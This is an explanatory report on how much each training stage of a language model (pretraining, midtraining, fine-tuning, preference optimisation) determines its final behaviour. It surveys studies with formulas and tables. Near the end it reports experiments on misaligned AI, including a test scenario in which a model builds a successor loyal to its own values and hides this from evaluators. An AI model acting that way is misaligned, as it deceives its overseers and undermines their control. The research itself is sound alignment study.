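# Which Stages of Training Most Determine a Language Model's Final Behaviour

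## What are the stages of training, and what would it mean for one of them to matter most?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write an answer, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. All of a finished model's behaviour follows from these probabilities, including whether it gets a date right, how long its answers run, which requests it refuses and what it does when a user is plainly wrong. Training sets the billions of numerical parameters that the network uses to compute the probabilities.

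Language models are trained in stages, each with its own data and objective, and each starting from the parameters the previous stage produced. The first stage uses far more text than the later ones, which use material that people or other AI models wrote or graded to shape behaviour. Researchers disagree about which stage most determines how the finished model behaves. A developer who finds a bad habit in a model needs to know which dataset to repair. Developers also need to know how much a component affects the finished model if they are considering letting an AI system design it while people design the rest.

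### From a text corpus to a base model

Pretraining comes first. Developers gather a very large corpus, mostly web pages, and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. With $s_1, \dots, s_k$ for the tokens of a document and $\theta$ for the parameters, training lowers the next-token loss

$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{k} \log p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t}).$$

A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model assigned it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the model assigned it 0.01. The formula does not measure whether the text is true or helpful. The network lowers its loss by learning whatever helps it predict how a text continues, including grammar, facts, the usual course of an argument, and the opinions and habits of the people who wrote the text.

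Developers shape pretraining by choosing what goes into the corpus. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reviews the methods, which include blocklists, simple statistical rules, classifiers that score each document, and weights that set how much of the mix comes from each source. Because pretraining corpora are so large, developers who tune the mix usually adjust whole sources at a time. The datasets in later stages are small enough that they can choose individual examples.

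Midtraining keeps the pretraining loss but changes the data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) defines it as an intermediate phase, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, that mixes general text with more specialised text such as code, mathematics and instructions. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers also use this phase to adjust the learning rate and increase the amount of text the model can take in at once.

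Pretraining produces the base model, which continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages, describes how a base model given a question about the capital of France may extend the pattern with a question about the capital of Germany.

### From a base model to an assistant

Post-training covers everything after the base model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts $x$ with example answers $y$ and train the model to reproduce the answers:

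$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the usual word for a language model when we think of it as choosing answers. This loss has the same form as the pretraining loss, but the dataset is far smaller and consists of requests and replies that someone selected as worth imitating, so the resulting model answers questions.

SFT needs a finished answer to copy. For qualities such as tone or politeness, people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out. Developers therefore collect preference data: two answers to one prompt, with a label that marks one as the winner $y_w$ and the other as the loser $y_l$. On these pairs they train a reward model, commonly a language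 model with its output layer swapped for one that returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, ties the numbers to the labels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even split among raters. With a lead of 1, the higher-scored answer wins 73% of the time, and with a lead of 3, it wins 95% of the time. Training lowers the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the answer the rater preferred, over all the pairs. Only the difference between two scores affects this probability, so a score has no meaning by itself. The formula also assumes that all raters share one scale of quality. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that real annotators differ in their values and in how careful they are, and that ignoring their disagreement can bias the reward.

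Then comes preference optimisation. Developers want answers with a high reward, but a model that chases reward without restraint may drift to answers on which the reward model's scores are worthless. So they keep a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the SFT model, as a reference, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

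The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. It averages the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the new model's answers. The average is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the new model shifts towards answers that were improbable under the old one. The weight $\beta$ controls how strongly this shift is penalised. One common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), works towards the maximum by repeatedly sampling answers, scoring them and making small changes to the parameters. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits the policy to the labelled pairs without a separate reward model.

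The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program replaces the reward model. The program runs the code that the model wrote, or compares the model's answer to a calculation with the known answer, and returns 1 or 0. RLVR doesn't require an estimate of what people like, but it works only where a program can check the result, and on hard tasks most attempts may score 0.

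The pipeline that Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) describe in *Alignment Pretraining* shows how much the stages differ in size. They pretrained a model on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained it on another 50 billion. They then ran SFT for two passes over 2.15 million conversations, about 4 billion tokens in all, and used DPO for preference optimisation on 270,000 pairs. They did not use RLVR. The base model was trained on well over a hundred times as many tokens as were used in SFT.

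The order and proportions of these stages vary between pipelines. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, went through two rounds of SFT alternating with two of reinforcement learning. Lambert describes several 2026 recipes in which developers train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into one. According to him, R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the base model, and post-training compute has grown dramatically since.

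### How far a reward can move a model

Preference optimisation has an unusually clean piece of mathematics behind it, and it bears directly on how to divide credit between early and late stages. For any prompt, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes a line. The objective equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. Everything that pretraining, midtraining and SFT did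 sits in the first factor. Everything that the preference data did sits in the second.

DPO comes from the same formula. Solved for the reward, it gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

and in the Bradley–Terry model, which needs only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss in the policy itself:

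$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%. The reward model scores B higher by 1, which under Bradley–Terry means that raters prefer B 73% of the time. The odds of B start at 1 to 9, and optimisation multiplies them by $e^{1/\beta}$. The first column of results below shows B's share at the optimum. The second shows B's share if earlier training had left B at 1% instead of 10%, and the third shows it if B starts at 10% but the reward has the wrong sign.

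| $\beta$ | B starts at 10% | B starts at 1% | B starts at 10%, reward reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 6.9% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 0.0005% |

At $\beta = 2$ the finished model is mostly the reference model, and the preference data barely show. At $\beta = 0.1$ a preference that one rater in four does not share has become a near certainty, and it hardly matters any more whether earlier training put B at 10% or at 1%. Same corpus, same SFT data, same preference labels: the balance between the earlier stages and the reward depends on one number that a developer picks. (The scale of the rewards matters in the same way, since doubling every reward has the effect of halving $\beta$.)

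The formula describes an optimum that actual training only approximates, and the approximation is worst for rare answers. Under the formula, at $\beta = 0.1$, a reward lead of about 2 would raise an answer's probability from one in a billion to one half. But PPO learns from answers the model produces, and the model would very probably never produce that one. An answer with a probability of exactly zero under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward.

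### What "influence" can mean

The most direct definition of a stage's influence asks what would have happened without it. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, write it as a difference. Let $\gamma(x, \theta)$ measure some behaviour of the model on input $x$, let $\theta_K$ be the final parameters, and let $\theta_K(0_S)$ be the parameters that would have resulted had training skipped every update in stage $S$. The effect of the stage is then

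$$\tau_S = \gamma(x, \theta_K) - \gamma(x, \theta_K(0_S)).$$

This measure is precise and suits some purposes, but it is rather useless when applied to a whole pipeline. If a developer skipped both pretraining and midtraining in a pipeline like the one above, post-training would start from a random network, with only about 4 billion tokens of conversation and the preference pairs to train it on. The resulting model would do almost everything badly, so nearly every ability of the finished model would be attributed to the two skipped stages. Developers choose between one corpus and another, or between two teams of annotators, rather than whether to skip both stages.

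*Average influence* fits such choices better. It is how much behaviour changes when a component varies over its ordinary range while the others stay fixed. *Worst-case influence* is how much behaviour could change if the component were faulty or badly designed. The two can differ greatly. In the example above, two competent reward models might disagree by a few tenths of a point about B, and at $\beta = 2$ even a reversed sign moves B only from 15% to 6%. At $\beta = 0.1$ the same mistake moves B from near certainty to 1 in 200,000. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives a reason to expect such gaps in practice: a reward model can be accurate on average over the pairs that people labelled and still fail under optimisation, because optimisation favours the answers that the reward model overrates.

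A third measure, *influence per example*, divides the change in behaviour by the amount of data that produced it. If a new pretraining corpus and a new SFT set each lowered an error rate by ten points in the pipeline of Tice and colleagues, their average influence would be equal, but the influence per token would be about 125 times greater for the SFT data. This is the measure that matters to anyone who has to pay for data or protect it from tampering.

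Finally, *persistence* is the share of an effect that survives later training. To measure it, one can compare two models right after the stage in which they differed, put both through the same later stages, and compare them again. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work by Maini and colleagues and by Sam and colleagues in which behaviours from pretraining were harder to remove in post-training than the reverse. Comparisons of persistence need some care because the last stage's effects have not been through any later training. They look strong partly because they are recent, and a user who fine-tunes the released model may remove them.

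All of these are expensive to measure for the early stages, because changing the corpus means training again from the beginning. Each run in the pipeline of Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on H100 processors, for a model well behind the frontier, and this was too much compute for them to repeat runs with different random seeds. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) proposes reducing the expense by placing many experiments in one pretraining run, but one experiment could alter the outcome of another. Zhang and colleagues avoid retraining by estimating a stage's effect from the recorded course of training. Their proven bound on the estimate's error grows exponentially with the number of steps that follow the stage, so the estimate is most trustworthy for late stages. The evidence is therefore uneven, because effects of post-training are easy to demonstrate on large models, while a missing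 demonstration for pretraining may only reflect the expense of running the experiment.

### Why the effects of stages do not add up

Suppose a team has an old and a new pretraining corpus and an old and a new SFT dataset. It trains all four combinations and counts how often each model misbehaves on a fixed test. The figures are invented:

| | Old SFT data | New SFT data |
|---|---|---|
| Old corpus | 40% | 10% |
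| New corpus | 20% | 8% |

The new SFT data lower the rate by 30 points with the old corpus and by 12 with the new one, an average of 21. The new corpus lowers it by 20 points with the old SFT data and by 2 with the new, an average of 11. On average, then, changing the SFT data has nearly twice the effect of changing the corpus. But the new corpus would lower the rate by 20 points for a team that cannot change its SFT data, and by only 2 for a team that has already improved them. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on whether the other has been made.

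When training stages interact, the credit each one gets depends on the order in which they are changed. Going from the old pipeline to the new one reduces misbehaviour by 32 points. The new corpus accounts for 20 of those points if it is introduced before the new SFT data, but only 2 if it is introduced afterwards. Proportions have the same problem, since the new corpus halves misbehaviour under the old SFT data but cuts it by only a fifth under the new.

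Many experiments would miss this because they vary one thing at a time. Starting from a rate of 40, a team that tried each change only separately would have measured gains of 20 and 30 points, and might expect 50 from the pair. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026), which tests components of a coding agent, makes the general point that if two components help only in combination, adding or removing them one at a time will not reveal it. The remedy is to test the combinations, but the number of runs doubles with each new component.

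How often interactions are large has to be measured. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) combined five changes to the architecture and optimiser of small language models and trained 16 of the 32 possible combinations twice. The largest gains mostly added together, with smaller interactions that recurred in the repeats. This gives some support to simple addition, but the five changes all concern how one network is built and optimised. There is more reason to expect dependence between stages, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters with pretraining on human chess games, then SFT on synthetic reasoning, then reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The speed at which reward rose during reinforcement learning increased roughly in line with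 the number of pretraining tokens, and a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics followed the same pattern. A figure for "the effect of reinforcement learning" in that pipeline would therefore mean little unless the amount of pretraining was also reported.

### The range and the behaviour

A complete table of combinations ranks the stages only for the versions included in it. Suppose the new SFT data in the invented example were replaced with a light edit of the old data that lowers the rate from 40% to 36%. With everything else at its old version, changing the corpus would then shift the rate by 20 points and changing the SFT data by only 4, although the corpus versions are the same as before. Someone who compares two nearly identical web corpora and two very different SFT datasets will conclude that SFT matters most, while very different corpora and similar SFT datasets will favour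 the conclusion that pretraining does. A ranking of stages therefore needs a stated range of versions for each stage, and it helps if the ranges are comparable in, for example, cost or what a competent team might plausibly do.

A claim that one stage matters most also has to name the behaviour, because a stage can affect one behaviour a good deal and another hardly at all. Liu, Neubig and Xiong found that a midtraining mix with 20% code lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's loss on Python after fine-tuning from 2.174 to 1.888. The same mix changed the loss on a set of general conversations by only 0.001.

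Two tests of what seems to be the same behaviour can also disagree. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compared models that saw aligned and misaligned material on different pretraining schedules and were then fine-tuned in the same way, on aligned samples only. When the models wrote freely, misaligned output fell close to zero under both schedules, with a negligible difference between them. But the two groups still responded differently to prompts built to trigger the misaligned rule. The pretraining schedule therefore appears irrelevant to the finished model if only free writing is tested, even though the second test reveals an effect that fine-tuning did not remove.

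## How much does post-training add to what the base model already has?

Researchers can measure what post-training adds by comparing how a base model and the assistant built on it answer the same questions. These studies mostly use ordinary test questions, so they show post-training's typical influence but show little about the worst case.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023 the best-known answer was that post-training adds very little. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that post-training (which they call "alignment") teaches it which formats to use with users. They reasoned that, if this is true, a rather small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

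"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens in total. It used no preference data or reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. They chose widely varied prompts, with answers all in the style of a helpful assistant.

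Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with assistants from April 2023 on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. LIMA also did better than a model fine-tuned from the same base on 52,000 examples.

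To find out which properties of the examples mattered, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on different datasets and had GPT-3.5 grade the answers from 1 to 6. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point. Training on Stack Exchange's varied questions gave better results than training on wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something, although the two sites differ in other ways. Increasing the number of examples up to sixteenfold made no difference. In a separate test, adding 30 conversations to LIMA's 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45% to 76%.

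The hypothesis contains two claims that are easy to confuse, one about where a model's abilities come from and one about how much data it takes to bring them out. LIMA is evidence for the second claim on chat prompts, where people chose between pairs of answers. It is weaker evidence for the first than it seems, because someone comparing two pleasant answers may not notice which one has the facts or the arithmetic right.

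### Comparing the models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence in next-token probabilities. They had a tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer so far, then recorded how highly the base model ranked the token the tuned model chose next.

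Across 1,000 prompts, the post-trained model's token was also the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions, and among its top three at 92.2%. In three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, only 5–7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. Many of these were words that organise an answer ("However", "Here", "To") or belong to refusals and warnings ("cannot", "sorry"). Words that carried the facts mostly matched. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

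In this comparison, the base model continues from text that the tuned model has written. Given an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The", it answers the question correctly, but it might never have produced that opening by itself. In an answer of 200 tokens, a rate of 6% means about 12 places where the base model would probably have chosen a different token, and any one of them could change the rest of the answer. For example, an answer that starts with "Sorry" usually becomes a refusal. The count therefore supports the view that the facts were already in the base model, but it doesn't measure how different the two models' answers would be if each wrote its own.

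Lin and colleagues also tested how well a base model does without post-training. Their method, URIAL, puts a general instruction and three worked examples in front of the user's question, 1,011 tokens in total. GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary prompts for qualities such as helpfulness and depth, and ChatGPT graded the answers to 200 harmful prompts for safety, all on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama-2 70B with URIAL averaged 4.74, slightly above the 4.67 of Meta's own chat version. Mistral 7B with URIAL scored 4.63, against 4.44 for its official tuned version. The weaker Llama-2 7B scored 4.33 with URIAL, below the 4.47 of its chat version.

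So a page of text can replace a lot of training, at least on these prompts and with these graders. But Lin and colleagues wrote that models may still need post-training for mathematics, coding and work as interactive agents.

### Style needs few examples and reasoning needs more

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, checked whether judgments of whole answers can substitute for tests of ability. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 training problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. On the GSM8K test, the LIMA-trained copy solved 14.7% of the problems and the GSM8K-trained copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using the LIMA team's instructions, it rated the LIMA-trained copy's answer better on 84.4% of the problems and the GSM8K-trained copy's answer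 better on 0.24%.

That result weakens LIMA's case more than any other, since LIMA's evidence consisted largely of such comparisons. The judge did better on questions that require several facts in a row, where it preferred the copy trained on that task, which was also more accurate.

The team then varied the number of examples, up to 10,000, for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, so each doubling of the data multiplied accuracy by about the same factor. They used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of error to see what was improving. Formatting errors levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training set, which was 7,500 problems for GSM8K.

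This refutes the claim that a few examples exhaust what post-training can do, but it is weaker evidence about where the ability came from. A model that improves over thousands of problems may be learning to reason, or it may be getting more reliable at using something it could already do, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both. Their curves also show how much the base model mattered. Models that started out better at a task stayed ahead at every amount of data, and larger models gained more from additional examples. They also report that post-training on multi-step questions made a model better at absorbing and using news from after its pretraining cutoff, which is hard to explain if post-training only changes format.

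Later work has mostly kept this division between style and reasoning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base and tuned models lies in a narrow band of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning may not be so superficial. In experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model, *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found that a little SFT on the form of an answer was enough to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, which then improved the reasoning itself. (How far such improvement can go beyond the base model is a separate dispute.)

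In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) trained 90 models to follow instructions and compared them with their base models, which they prompted with solved examples. The tuned models tended to do well on the same tasks as the base models. The researchers conclude that pretraining data limit what a tuned model can solve, with some further influence from the tuning data. The similar results fit that conclusion, but some tasks are harder than others for any model, which alone would produce the same pattern.

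### Isolating the shallow part

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to separate the shallow effects of post-training from the deep ones. A language model passes text through many layers, which combine information from different tokens into a list of numbers $h_t$. A final matrix $W$ turns $h_t$ into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues count a change as superficial if altering $W$ alone can produce it, because such a change affects which token the model picks but leaves the processing before it untouched.

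They start with a base model, freeze all its layers and add a trainable correction $\Delta W$ to the final matrix. The base model then computes its token scores as

$$(W_b + \Delta W)\,h_t .$$

They train $\Delta W$ to make the corrected base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the tuned model's, measured by KL divergence. They use the tuned model's probabilities as the target, with no new example answers, so that $\Delta W$ doesn't pick up knowledge from elsewhere. If the corrected base model still performs worse than the tuned model, the remaining difference must come from deeper in the model, or at least from something this method can't capture.

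The table gives their results for Llama-2. The third column shows base models that they fine-tuned on LIMA's examples for comparison.

| Test | Base model | Base tuned on LIMA's examples | Base with corrected final matrix | Meta's chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 3.7% | 5.8% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Mathematics, 13B | 6.6% | 11.4% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthfulness, 7B | 34% | 42% | 66% | 68% |
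| Truthfulness, 13B | 23% | 51% | 55% | 71% |
| Unsafe answers, 7B (score, lower is better) | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Unsafe answers, 13B (score, lower is better) | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The corrected matrix matched full post-training on harmful requests and on a test for toxic language. On average, it recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. In one mathematics problem, about the total price of some pastries, the 7B base model added up the wrong numbers. With the corrected matrix, it worked through the steps in the right order and reached \$204 + \$160 + \$330, but made an arithmetic error and answered \$894. The chat model gave the correct total of \$694.

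The method is biased, though, because a change that is shallow in this sense can involve far more parameters than a deep one. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, a later reply to Chen and colleagues, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) object that there is no reason to limit "superficial" to what a single matrix can do. They trained only the output layer of another model on GSM8K and found that this was neither a compact nor an accurate way to adapt it.

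### The elicitation view

Lambert agrees with part of the hypothesis but still calls it wrong. His textbook's "elicitation" view is that the base model determines most of what the finished model could become, and post-training brings it out. He compares the base model to a Formula 1 chassis. Teams start each year with a new chassis, but the best teams gain more from improving everything around it during the season than from changing the chassis. His example is OLMoE, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 in a second version that left most of the pretraining unchanged.

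The elicitation view and the superficial alignment hypothesis both place a model's potential in the base model, but they differ on the work needed to bring it out. According to Lambert, training on a few thousand examples can change a model a good deal and improve its scores on chat evaluations, but those gains often do not carry over to harder tasks, which is why Meta would not have trained its own chat models on LIMA's dataset alone. He also notes that developers can now train a base model with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and get a model that writes out long chains of reasoning and scores higher on a range of reasoning tests. Writing out each step changes which problems the model solves, so it is more than a matter of style.

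Lambert uses "post-training" more broadly than usual here to include midtraining, which makes the effect look larger than it would for SFT and preference optimisation alone. As reinforcement learning takes up more of the computing budget, he now expects the elicitation view to remain correct only for lighter post-training that specialises an existing model. For comparison, the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open reasoning model from late 2025, ran for four weeks on 200 processors.

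### How many bits does it take to adapt a model?

Much of this disagreement comes from words such as "knowledge" and "superficial", which the original hypothesis left undefined. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose to replace them with a length. Take a task $T$, such as solving grade-school mathematics problems, and a target score $\delta$, such as 90% correct. The complexity of the task is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target:

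$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

Without access to a model, that program would have to contain everything needed to read English and do arithmetic, so it would presumably be enormous. The conditional complexity $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can call a model with parameters $\theta$, not counting the model itself. According to the hypothesis, $C(T_\delta)$ is high and $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is low for many tasks of practical interest.

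Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any working program gives an upper limit on its length. The researchers built three kinds of program, containing either a compressed prompt, a compressed set of training examples with the code to fine-tune on them, or a small set of additional weights. LIMA's thousand examples and URIAL's prompt can therefore be compared by program length.

The programs were very short. One of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the base model Olmo3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, where the base models they tested scored at most 29.6% without adaptation. Reaching 78.4% took a program of about 151 kilobytes, some 275 times as long, and still longer programs hardly improved on that. Their answer to Raghavendra and colleagues is that a short program can reach a high score even if the last few points take a much longer one, so the hypothesis has to be stated for a particular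 score.

They also ran the comparison before and after post-training. Post-training raised the mathematics score of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 58.4% to 82.8%, and its instruction-following score from 49.6% to 70.5%. It also shortened the programs. For the pretrained SmolLM3, the mathematics score levelled off only at a program length of about 6.2 gigabytes. For the post-trained models, increasing the length beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made almost no difference.

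Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making existing abilities easy to reach. They also mention a simpler explanation for at least part of it, which is that the post-training data for both models they compared, SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, included the training data for these two benchmarks. A model already trained on a benchmark's training data needs little further adaptation to do well on it. The 24-point rise in mathematics is also hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training only makes existing abilities easier to reach, because none of their programs got the pretrained SmolLM3 to 82.8%. A better program might, since their program lengths are only upper limits. Some of the rise may also come from midtraining, because the pretrained models in most of their experiments were checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining.

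A short program can still be hard to find. The researchers count only the length of the finished program, not the search that produced it. The 545-byte program took many trials with different methods and settings, just as LIMA's examples took a lot of selecting and writing by hand.

### A cheap change can have large consequences

Post-training could greatly affect how the finished model behaves even if it needs only a few kilobytes of information. The number of bits in an instruction depends on how many alternatives it has to choose between, not on how much the choice matters. For example, ten bits are enough to pick one behaviour out of 1,024 that a model can already produce, whether that behaviour is answering in rhyme or helping with a fraud.

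The KL divergence, which preference optimisation uses to measure how far a model has moved, has the same property. Let $\pi(A)$ be the probability that a base model's answer to some prompt shows behaviour $A$. The smallest shift that makes $A$ certain is

$$\min_{\pi' :\, \pi'(A)=1} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) = \log_2 \frac{1}{\pi(A)} \text{ bits}.$$

If a base model complies with a dangerous request half the time and refuses the other half, one bit of information is enough to make it either always comply or always refuse. The two resulting models would never respond to that request in the same way. A change can therefore be "superficial", in the sense that it adds little information to a good base model, and still have a large effect on behaviour.

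Interventions that some definitions would class as superficial can change a model's safety substantially, for better or worse. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, correcting one matrix lowered the unsafe-answer score of Llama-2 7B from 0.66 to zero, while training on LIMA's thousand examples raised it to 0.84. Only 13 of those examples had toxic or malicious prompts, and even the much larger model that Zhou and colleagues trained on them gave a safe answer to just 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent. URIAL, a single page of text that includes an example reply to a question about torturing a friend, raised the safety grade of Llama-2 7B from 1.57 to 4.29 out of 5.

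Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) test this more systematically in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. They froze a model and trained only one list of numbers per layer, which they added to the model's internal state. Because they added the same numbers for every input, any difference between the answers to two questions has to come from the frozen model. Across 18 models and 17 tasks with labelled answers, this method raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices, reached 74.5% with roughly a hundred times as many trained parameters.

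This strongly supports the claim that a small change can adapt a model to tasks of this kind, though it is only weak evidence about long chains of reasoning. The same experiments also show that such a change can determine many different behaviours. In 14 models, the team trained a separate push for each of 75 behaviours, including languages, personas and output formats. Within a given model, every push has the same number of parameters, and only their values determine whether the model answers in French or takes on a persona.

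A push was limited in what it could bring out. When the team fine-tuned models with LoRA on arbitrary new rules, such as a made-up letter cipher, the constant part of the change preserved 74% of the gain, compared with 88% for traits such as language and persona. The team also repeated the experiment on checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2 7B. By 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a push could raise the model's accuracy at classifying text from 57% to 86%. On expert and science questions, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most frequent answer until pretraining reached 105 billion tokens.

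## Does changing the pretraining data change the finished model?

Comparing a base model with the assistant built on it shows what post-training added, but not whether a different corpus would have led to a different assistant. Testing that requires pretraining several models on different data and giving them all the same post-training. Because of the cost, few such experiments exist, and most use small models. They mainly concern values and safety. They also measure average influence, which may not reflect the effect of an unusually large change, such as a developer adding millions of documents to alter one kind of behaviour.

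### Text about AI in the corpus

The web contains many stories about AI systems that deceive people, seize power or refuse to be switched off, as well as many warnings from researchers about these dangers. A language model learns from this text how an AI system is likely to act. According to the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, when a developer then tells the model that it is an AI system, it will act like the AI systems in this text. Behaviour is "misaligned" when the model pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend.

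Tice and colleagues tested this by pretraining four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The first learned from unfiltered web text. For the second, they used keywords such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "LLM" to find and remove documents about AI. This removed about 9% of the corpus, which they replaced with more of the remaining text. The third and fourth versions learned from the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of all tokens, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The AI takes the misaligned option in the third version's documents and the aligned option in the fourth's. The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers and film plots.

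The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators. For 2,671 of the questions, the team had generated synthetic documents about similar scenarios, averaging about 2,800 of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they are the better test of whether the model learned anything general. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

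| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned stories added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned stories added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned stories had by far the largest effect, which also appeared on the held-out questions. The misaligned stories added 6 points on the questions they matched and none on the others.

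Some of the misaligned choices behind the unfiltered model's 45% score may come from indecision rather than from an expectation that AI systems misbehave. The team asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that guessed, or always picked the first option, would score 50%. Of all their models, the unfiltered one had the strongest tendency to favour one position.

The effect was also rather narrow. The versions hardly differed on a standard personality test. Other uplifting text used in midtraining, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with a steadfast AI companion, worked much less well than the targeted documents. Tice and colleagues suspect the main reason may be that the targeted documents resembled the test questions.

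### What remains after post-training

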